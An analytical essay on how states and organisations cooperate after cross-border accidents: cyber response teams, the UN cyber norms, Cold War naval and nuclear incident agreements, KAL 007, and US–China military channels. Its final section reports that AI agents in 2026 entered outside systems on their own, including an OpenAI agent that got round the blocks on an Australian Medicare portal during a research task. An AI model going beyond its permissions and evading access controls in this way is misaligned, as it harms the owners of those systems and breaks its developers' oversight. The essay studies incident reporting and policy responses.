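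Computer emergency response teams tell each other which computers are infected, which addresses an attack is coming from and how to repair a flaw. A team can send another country a list of infected machines without saying who infected them, and both countries benefit if the recipient cleans them up. This cooperation can therefore continue when relations are bad. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea meet regularly, and a wider Asia-Pacific network includes teams from both China and Taiwan.

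Political conflict can interrupt cooperation between security teams. FIRST, an international association of these teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Rivals also doubt that the information they share stays with defenders. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could give its intelligence services a head start. Later that year, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that websites worldwide use, and told the volunteers abroad who maintain it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The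 engineer had followed normal good practice, and a penalty like this could make other companies slower to warn foreigners.

### The UN norms and the contact directory

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states use computer networks, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, and should assist when another state asks for help against an attack on its infrastructure. They should also encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, and should not harm each other's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. The norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts against foreign computers resembles the no-harm rule from the Trail smelter case.

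Because of the word "knowingly", the norm does not cover a careless software update, and probably would not cover most cases like those of 2026 in which AI models entered outside computer systems. None of the 11 norms requires a state to warn others about an accident that began on its territory. If the attribution to Russia is correct, NotPetya plainly violated the norm on critical infrastructure. Four days before it struck, a new group of experts ended its talks without a report, mostly because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence and countermeasures applies to cyberattacks.

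The negotiations recovered, and in July 2025 governments agreed by consensus on a permanent forum, the first for this subject at the UN (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. Two thematic groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, a review conference will follow every five years. Global Partners Digital (2026), a British advocacy group, warned in April that the consensus rule could slow the mechanism as much as it slowed its predecessor.

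The July session reopened an old dispute over whether states need new binding rules. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, confirms that Russia wants them. According to the United Nations transcript for 22 July, the American delegate rejected any suggestion that states need new obligations and said they should carry out the norms they already have. Delegates also argued about who could attend. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that states blocked several outside organisations, which some governments thought deprived the meeting of expertise.

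The forum has also taken over the directory of contact points that the UN opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom others can reach in an emergency, and the UN sends them test messages. Russia's delegate said in July that 125 states had joined. He also complained that some contacts never answer and that some governments, especially those that accuse other states of cyberattacks, ignore Russian requests "for political reasons".

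Germany described the opposite experience. A state it did not name kept sending it the same message, even after Germany's cyber agency had replied and recommended another German authority for the request. The two delegates may have been describing the same correspondence, since Germany has publicly accused Russia of cyberattacks. If so, the directory carried messages between rivals, but both sides still had complaints.

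The quarrel reflects a disagreement about what the directory is for. Russia presents it as an alternative to public attribution. Britain's delegate said that a victim of a deliberate state campaign might reasonably choose not to use it, and that its existence does not limit anyone's right to name the attacker. Private questions can prevent a mistaken accusation, as Russia argues, and Côte d'Ivoire also warned against premature ones. But a rule that made victims ask privately first would most benefit states that were behind attacks. The European Union takes a narrower view of the directory than either Russia or Britain. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls it useful where states have no other contacts and says that it should not replace existing ones.

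Small countries often have too few staff. Vanuatu told the meeting that the same few officials have to operate every channel. Thailand asked for an urgency field to be added to the standard message form. The Dominican Republic said direct technical help between countries had mattered most during a ransomware crisis in its region a few years earlier. In its view, measures like the directory build trust in advance but are not necessarily usable in real time.

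South Africa invited members to share success stories about help they had received through the directory during an incident, which suggests that few had come forward. No government is publicly known to have used it in a serious incident with a rival. WannaCry and NotPetya happened years before the directory opened. The CrowdStrike outage came ten weeks after, but those affected already knew to contact CrowdStrike rather than another government.

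Rivals have used other lines for cyber incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send each other messages about them through the centres they had set up to prevent accidental nuclear war. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The Russian reply was noncommittal, and two months later the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats. The channel delivered the message reliably, but such channels can do little about deliberate operations.

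The United States and Russia cooperated more when the attackers were criminals. In 2021 ransomware gangs based in Russia shut down an American fuel pipeline and attacked a major meat producer, and President Joe Biden raised the problem with Putin at a summit in Geneva. Officials from both countries then held regular talks. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of a gang called REvil and said it had acted on an American request. The suspects worked for neither government, so cooperating did not require either one to admit to anything. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and in April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel for these talks.

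## Military near-misses between the United States, the Soviet Union and China

The channel American and Russian officials used to discuss ransomware closed in less than a year. The two countries' navies kept another channel open for almost five decades, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a civil airliner. The United States and China signed an agreement for a similar channel in 1998, but China has repeatedly refused to talk in the first days after an accident.

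### Collisions at sea and the 1972 agreement

In May 1967 a Soviet destroyer scraped the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and another Soviet warship hit her the next day. The Walker had been trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. A year later a Soviet bomber making close passes by another carrier, the USS Essex, crashed into the Norwegian Sea, and the bomber's whole crew died. Captains and pilots on both sides made such approaches deliberately, to spy, to get in the way or to rehearse an attack. Most did not mean to crash, but the other side could have mistaken a crash for the start of a war.

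These encounters became more frequent because the Soviet Union built up its navy after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and began to follow American ships around the world. The United States proposed talks in 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, the same month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier Ark Royal and lost two sailors. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev.

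The Federation of American Scientists summarises its main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions and must not interfere with the other side's formations.
- A ship that is spying on another must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side, and ships must not shine lights on its bridges.
- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
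- Each side should give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

The agreement allows each navy to keep spying on the other. It sets no minimum distance between ships, because the Americans rejected a Soviet proposal for one. At American insistence, it also does not cover submerged submarines shadowing each other, although submarines collided too. As late as 1992, an American submarine hit a Russian one near Murmansk.

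In the first year the navies also agreed on signals that let a captain tell a foreign ship, for example, that he was about to launch aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés at the two embassies. Delegations led by admirals met once a year in alternating capitals to review the past year's incidents.

Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in 1973, told his team to be completely honest and not to try to learn any secrets. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When asked where it was, Weinel said his side had not finished searching it, though he never understood why he said so. Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising his honesty. The meeting then produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

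Winkler writes in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the US Navy stamped papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The admission was probably easier to make because it would not appear in the press.

The agreement seems to have worked. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats a retired American admiral's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because relations between the two governments were improving anyway. But relations were much worse in 1985, when the navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one, so he had little reason to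 praise Soviet conduct. He had also said that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after American delegates raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

### Why the naval reviews survived

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States counted six violations of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the agreement's review in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, answered that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The US delegation went as planned but declined the usual lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary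 IncSea Celebrations*). Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1981, the Americans took the visiting Soviet delegation to the Smithsonian museums and a hardware store, whereas they had shown the 1979 delegation New York and Newport.

The longest interruption of those years came in 1985, when the Pentagon postponed the review for six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed as its territory, so the dispute was about the law. The two governments settled it in September 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of that right. That June they had signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which forbids interference with the other side's command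 networks (United Nations 1990).

Both navies had something to gain from the rules. American and Soviet ships spied on each other, and either side could lose a crew. Captain Edward Melanson, who attended several reviews, thought the Soviet navy also valued the prestige of dealing directly with the Americans, which the Soviet army could not do. According to a review of Winkler's book by Air University, the US Air Force's college, navies can cooperate partly because of political tension. Twelve NATO members eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

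The U.S. Navy reported that American and Russian officers still met in 2018 and 2019. They skipped 2020 because of COVID-19 and then met again, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S., Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations*. The agreement was still in force in late 2023, although the war in Ukraine had greatly strained it.

### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. The bombs scattered plutonium over the ice but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear blast there could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. During the arms talks that began the following year, Washington and Moscow found that they both worried about such accidents.

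The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. State Department, 1971) on 30 September 1971. It requires each government to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Each must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with them, where these could create the same risk. A government that plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory towards the other must say so in advance. The two governments agreed to send urgent messages over the hotline they had set up in 1963.

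As in the nuclear convention of 1986, the state that has the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. Neither government made much use of the duty to report when its warning systems failed. On 9 November 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and the United States sent up fighters before officers realised the mistake. Brezhnev read about it in the press and complained to President Jimmy Carter, whose officials rejected the complaint as inaccurate. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five American missiles, probably because of reflected sunlight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. It is debatable whether the duty covered such alarms, since a phantom missile may not count as an unidentified object. Admitting that a warning system is unreliable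 also gives a rival information it could use in an attack.

The duty to announce launches was easier to keep. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital for exchanging messages about arms and accidents. The United Nations copy of the agreement shows that they also reaffirmed their agreements of 1971 and 1972. In 1988 they agreed to use the centres to announce every long-range ballistic missile test. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find that modest bilateral agreements on launch notices have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed.

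A launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it gets from the foreign ministry to the military. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, but it warned Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

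### Korean Air Lines 007

Early on 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The plane was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage, and over five hours it had accidentally drifted about 500 kilometres off course, across two heavily guarded parts of the Soviet Far East. The Soviets fired deliberately, but an American spy plane had flown in the area that night, and Soviet commanders probably thought the airliner was a military intruder.

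Moscow first said the plane had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, and did not admit shooting it down until 6 September. President Ronald Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity. The October bulletin of the U.S. State Department (1983) collected statements by Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz and others. The United States played recordings of the Soviet pilot's radio messages to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution condemning the shooting. Several Western countries suspended flights by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, for some weeks. American intelligence analysts concluded within days that Soviet air defence had probably misidentified the plane, but officials kept suggesting that Moscow had knowingly killed civilians. At the end of September the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused American intelligence of staging a provocation. In 1984, *One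 Year Later*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, still used the shooting to make a broader case against the Soviet government.

Soviet investigators recovered the flight recorders that autumn but pretended to keep searching for them. Ministers advised Andropov to keep the recorders secret because Western governments could use the data to support their own version of events. Yeltsin revealed this in 1992. The next year the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, used the tapes to conclude that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading without noticing.

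The agency had already suggested navigation error as an explanation in 1983. A US government document in the Reagan Library supported it by listing similar mistakes. An airliner with three separate navigation systems had strayed 600 to 700 miles off course over the North Atlantic. Aeroflot's own crews had made four large errors since June 1982, of between 75 and about 300 kilometres, the last of them three weeks after the shooting. These cases badly weaken the Soviet argument that an airline crew could not have strayed so far by accident.

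While the accusations continued, governments agreed on two joint safety measures. In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and confirms that a state may order an intruding airliner to land. The amendment needed 102 ratifications and came into force only in 1998. It could not have prevented the downing of Iran Air 655 in July 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people. The United States expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

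The other measure, a telephone link between control centres, dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. On the night of the shooting, Soviet radar crews could see the plane but did not know what it was, and the controllers in Anchorage and Tokyo who knew its identity did not know where it was. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported in May that the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had finished a third round of talks on preventing a repeat. In July they agreed on a direct line between the centres at Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East.

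The three governments could set up the link without agreeing on why the plane had strayed or whether Moscow had known it was civilian. The link connected civilian controllers, so it revealed no secrets. The governments therefore treated Korean Air Lines 007 as both a shared risk and an occasion for blame. It is a harder test than Chernobyl because the Soviet government was lying about evidence it held.

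The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement held up in its hardest test, in autumn 1983, when Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The United States protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The harassment stopped, and Soviet officers were conciliatory at the 1984 review.

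### The United States and China

Washington and Beijing signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998, about three years after an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine confronted each other in the Yellow Sea. Like the Soviet agreement, it provides for annual meetings with confidential records, but at first it had no rules of conduct or signals. The Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase sounded too much like the Cold War. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose the agreement as a model for talks on AI.

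On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Washington said Wang had flown recklessly, while Beijing said the American plane had veered into his and demanded an apology. No joint investigation took place, and the two governments have never agreed on the cause.

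After an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Calls had also gone unanswered in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said the bombing was a mistake caused by wrong maps, but most Chinese people did not believe it. In 2001 the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, negotiated the release of the plane's crew with a letter saying that his government was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the plane's unauthorised landing. The letter accepted no responsibility for the collision.

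The 1998 agreement gave the two militaries a forum for arguing about the collision. They held a special meeting on Guam that September and another in Beijing in December. But they adopted no new joint safety measure within five years, so the collision led only to blame. In March 2009, Chinese vessels obstructed an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable. Two of the vessels were cargo ships, which a navy agreement would not cover. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists called the 1998 agreement evidently inadequate.

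In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on better rules in a memorandum that copied the 1972 ban on simulated attacks and adopted signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed that April. They added an annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese approaches to American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. According to Winkler's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over American forces in the region, said that Chinese pilots had orders to be aggressive. If he was right, the rules failed because Beijing wanted tense encounters, and better signals would not have helped.

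In early February 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China expressed regret and said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon, cancelled the secretary of state's visit to Beijing and put six Chinese organisations on an export blacklist. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused and later said the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for a call.

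Both accounts of the balloon may be partly true. American officials told reporters it had probably strayed off course, and the Pentagon later said the balloon had collected no intelligence over the United States. China could have warned Washington as soon as it lost control, but that would have meant discussing a surveillance programme. Russia behaved differently the next month, when one of its fighters struck an American drone over the Black Sea. Its defence minister spoke to Austin the following day, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia.

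### Why Beijing does not answer

China's strongest objection is to where the accidents happen. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China far more often than Chinese ones patrol close to the United States. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to prevent incidents was for countries to keep their warships and aircraft away from others' waters and airspace. On this view, agreeing to rules for safe encounters means accepting the encounters. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

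The objection reflects a legal dispute. The law of the sea gives a coastal state economic rights up to 200 nautical miles out, and Beijing claims that these also let it stop foreign military surveillance there. The United States and most other countries disagree. The Soviet Union did not make this claim, because it also wanted to spy off foreign coasts. Its disagreement with Washington over territorial waters was narrow enough to settle within two years.

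China also suspends contact as a penalty. It cancelled the maritime meetings, among other talks, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden had agreed to reopen military contacts. Elmgren and Koh write that China never formally suspended the line between the defence ministries but left it unused in 2022 and 2023. Calls on the line also need 48 hours' notice. Bureaucracy is probably another reason China is slow to respond. A Chinese officer can hardly answer for the government before the party leadership has decided what to say, and in 2001 the leaders relied on the navy for an account of its own pilot's conduct.

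China's argument that safety agreements encourage risky behavior, like seat belts for speeding drivers, has some merit. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union made it safer for them to spy on each other, and neither side stopped. But American surveillance flights near China continued without its consent after the 2001 collision, so refusing to talk made them more dangerous without ending them. China now also sends its own intelligence ships near Hawaii and Alaska, and their crews would benefit from the same rules.

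Americans, too, have been wary of a closer copy of the Soviet agreement. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 talks, argues that it would give undue prestige to a Chinese navy that was not the equal of America's, and would not cover the fishing boats and coastal patrol ships that did most of the harassing. The second objection still holds. The first is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carriers when he wrote and has three today. It may have been wrong even then, since prestige helped to keep the Soviet navy committed to its agreement. Winkler suggests that Beijing would find it harder to suspend an accord between the two governments than one between their defence ministries.

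### Safety technology for rivals

A government can also reduce the risk of a rival's accident by helping to make the rival's weapons safer. The United States has offered this help unevenly. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, uses interviews and archives to compare four cases:

| Recipient | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
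| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The basic technology was the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The early versions were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own once they knew the idea, so the Americans could describe it without sharing a design. Later devices are much harder to explain. Some are designed to distinguish the forces of a missile flight from those of a fall off a lorry, and advice on fitting them may reveal how the warhead itself works.

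Ding argues that complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together and can't easily write down. Scientists therefore need to cooperate for a long time and build trust before they can help a rival without giving away secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust after the Cold War. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories also began in the 1990s but collapsed by the end of the decade amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

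Ding challenges older explanations that focus on the giver's motives. An American government might not want to seem to approve of a new nuclear arsenal, or might fear that a country with safer weapons would handle them more boldly. China has the same complaint about rules at sea as that second fear. That fear could also explain why Pakistan got so little help, since it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and American sanctions followed. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon.

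With four cases, it is difficult to separate technology from politics. Russia in the 1990s was a poor and fairly friendly country with thousands of badly guarded warheads, which was reason enough to help it. Ding's best evidence is the comparison between the Soviet Union and China. The United States told an enemy about the locks on its nuclear weapons around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, yet refused more complex help to a China that it was trading with. A sceptic could answer that the Soviet arsenal was far larger, so an accident there would have been more dangerous to Americans. But the difference in technology explains why Washington could help Moscow in 1962 without first building trust, and the size of the arsenal does not.

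## AI models that entered outside computer systems in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an AI model broke into the non-public part of an Australian government website. The model belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, whose researchers had asked it to look up public spending on medicines. Nobody had told it to break in. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the agency that runs the site. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach and rebuked the company while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

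Australia and the United States are close allies, so distrust like that between Washington and Beijing did not prevent a phone call. The case therefore shows how a government treats a foreign accident when it has little desire to quarrel with the country where the accident began.

The definition of a cross-border accident depends on what people intended, and neither Albanese nor his deputy, Richard Marles, accused OpenAI of ordering the break-in, although the model's individual actions look like a hacker's. Marles likened the breach to the model climbing a fence that was not very high. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

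### What the model reached

The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, without a person directing each one. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to a portal that academics often use, which has statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the portal. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent found a way round the blocks.

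Albanese said the agent had reached public and non-public files, but that the government did not believe it had seen any personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, official transcript, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that the company had found no evidence that it had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it.

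The two sides differ on what the agent changed. Albanese said Services Australia told him that it wrote files to an internal server. In its email, OpenAI mentioned only one small test file, which the model created and then read back. Both accounts could be true if the agency was counting test files, or if Albanese used the plural loosely. But he spoke two days after OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, so he may have known more than the email disclosed. The difference matters because an agent that can write to a server might also alter the figures on it. A government review could have settled the question, but the government has published only the review's recommendations.

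Some of the other contradictions in the reporting are easier to resolve:

- Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as containing private information. They probably mean non-public information, since they also write that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records.
- ABC News dates the breach to 18 July. Albanese said 18 June, and the documents put it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. July is almost certainly a slip.

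It is less clear why anyone wanted the figures. Albanese assumed a commercial reason, whereas OpenAI has described the activity as internal training and evaluation. If the company is right, the question about medicines was probably an exercise whose answer nobody needed.

### Eighty-three days

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
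| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre |
| About 18 September | The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, hears of it |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
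| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse. The company found the breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs, a search it seems to have begun after one of its agents broke into another company in July. Under the International Law Commission's standard for states, the duty to notify begins when someone learns of the emergency. If that standard applied to companies, only the second delay would count against OpenAI.

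Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the second delay happened because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). The 1986 nuclear convention follows the same principle by letting states send the details after the first warning.

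Albanese complained about the manner of the warning as well as the delay. OpenAI had emailed it to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Telephoning the government's cyber security agency would have been better, but the mailbox was meant for reports of security flaws. Services Australia staff checked it in what the documents call a "daily sweep", yet took almost 36 hours to notice the email. A weekend then passed before they began to test whether the flaw was real.

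When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to open the email, Albanese skipped to 15 September, the day Services Australia alerted the cyber security centre. On 23 November, Gallagher tabled a fuller record of almost 100 pages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. It shows that the warning took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to such incidents. As with the cyanide spill at Baia Mare, much of the delay arose between offices of the same government.

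The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the Australian government was ready, which probably helped to bring the announcement forward. The public learned of the breach five days after the prime minister's office did. OpenAI and Services Australia had each let much more time pass.

Nobody in Australia had noticed the agent. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI faced no outside detection like the Swedish radiation readings that put pressure on Moscow in 1986. The meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues would suggest that a company in this position would stay silent, since it could expect trouble if it reported the breach and had a good chance of escaping notice if it did not. OpenAI reported it anyway. One likely reason is that its search had found many other victims,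 and it could hardly hope to keep the matter quiet while writing to dozens of organisations.

### A rebuke for the company

In his opening statement in New York, Albanese named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the US government. He said he had spoken to Altman that day to express Australia's "extreme concern", and he told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The Australian government said it would examine whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the federal police.

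None of this was recrimination of the kind seen in the older cases, because it targeted a company and not the state where the accident began. Marles came closest to criticising Washington when he called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards and without guardrails". The American government is best placed to require guardrails of OpenAI, but he did not say so.

Australia could in principle have gone further and tried to hold the United States responsible for a private company's AI model, as the Trail tribunal held Canada responsible for a private smelter. But the argument would have been weak because the harm was neither grave nor physical. A statistics site had to close, and officials had to move its data to a safer system. The UN norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts would not have helped either, because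 even OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done until weeks later.

Australia also depends on the United States for its defence. This dependence, its weak legal claim and OpenAI's admission of the facts would each explain why it blamed OpenAI alone, so the case can't show which mattered most. It does count against the idea that governments accuse foreigners mainly under public pressure, because Albanese accused OpenAI in the same statement in which he announced the breach. But he may have anticipated public anger, and the breach helped his argument for an AI law that his government already wanted.

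About a day before the Medicare breach became public, President Donald Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject calls for countries to rein in AI together, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see'*. The speech was not a response to the breach, but it made a joint US–Australian response through new international limits unlikely. Albanese disagreed with Trump in public, and in his address to the Assembly the day after the announcement he urged countries to put aside their differences and deal with AI collectively, as The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reported. Altman sided with Albanese. ABC News reported that he was among the heads of AI companies who had appealed to the UN that Wednesday to regulate their technology.

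Trump's objection to limits on AI did not prevent all cooperation. In the same month, the United States agreed with China to open a channel for AI incidents. But the warning about the Medicare portal came to Australia from a company, not from the American government.

### Hugging Face, Claude and a hundred notices

The Medicare portal was one of many computer systems that AI agents entered without permission in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent being tested had reached the open internet and hacked a prominent startup in an "unprecedented incident", according to the Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. The startup was Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world.

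The Hugging Face breach was mainly a matter between two American companies, but it was at least a near-miss for other states. Developers in many countries download software from the site, so a change to its files might have reached them much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached airlines and hospitals. The breach also appears to have led to the discovery of the Medicare breach in Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of how the company became aware of the Medicare breach with the Hugging Face incident.

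Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, disclosed that its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. This is some reassurance, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that it rests on Anthropic's review of its own transcripts. Committee members had no independent way to check Anthropic's account or OpenAI's, although a company that volunteers embarrassing findings has earned somewhat more trust than one that reports only good news.

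The number of known breaches grew as OpenAI searched. By early October it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks such incidents, reported a notice about a sixth. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misalignment, its term for cases in which an AI system does things its users did not intend. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost over $500,000 a day. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, or might not have kept the records needed for one, so it might never learn of its own accidents.

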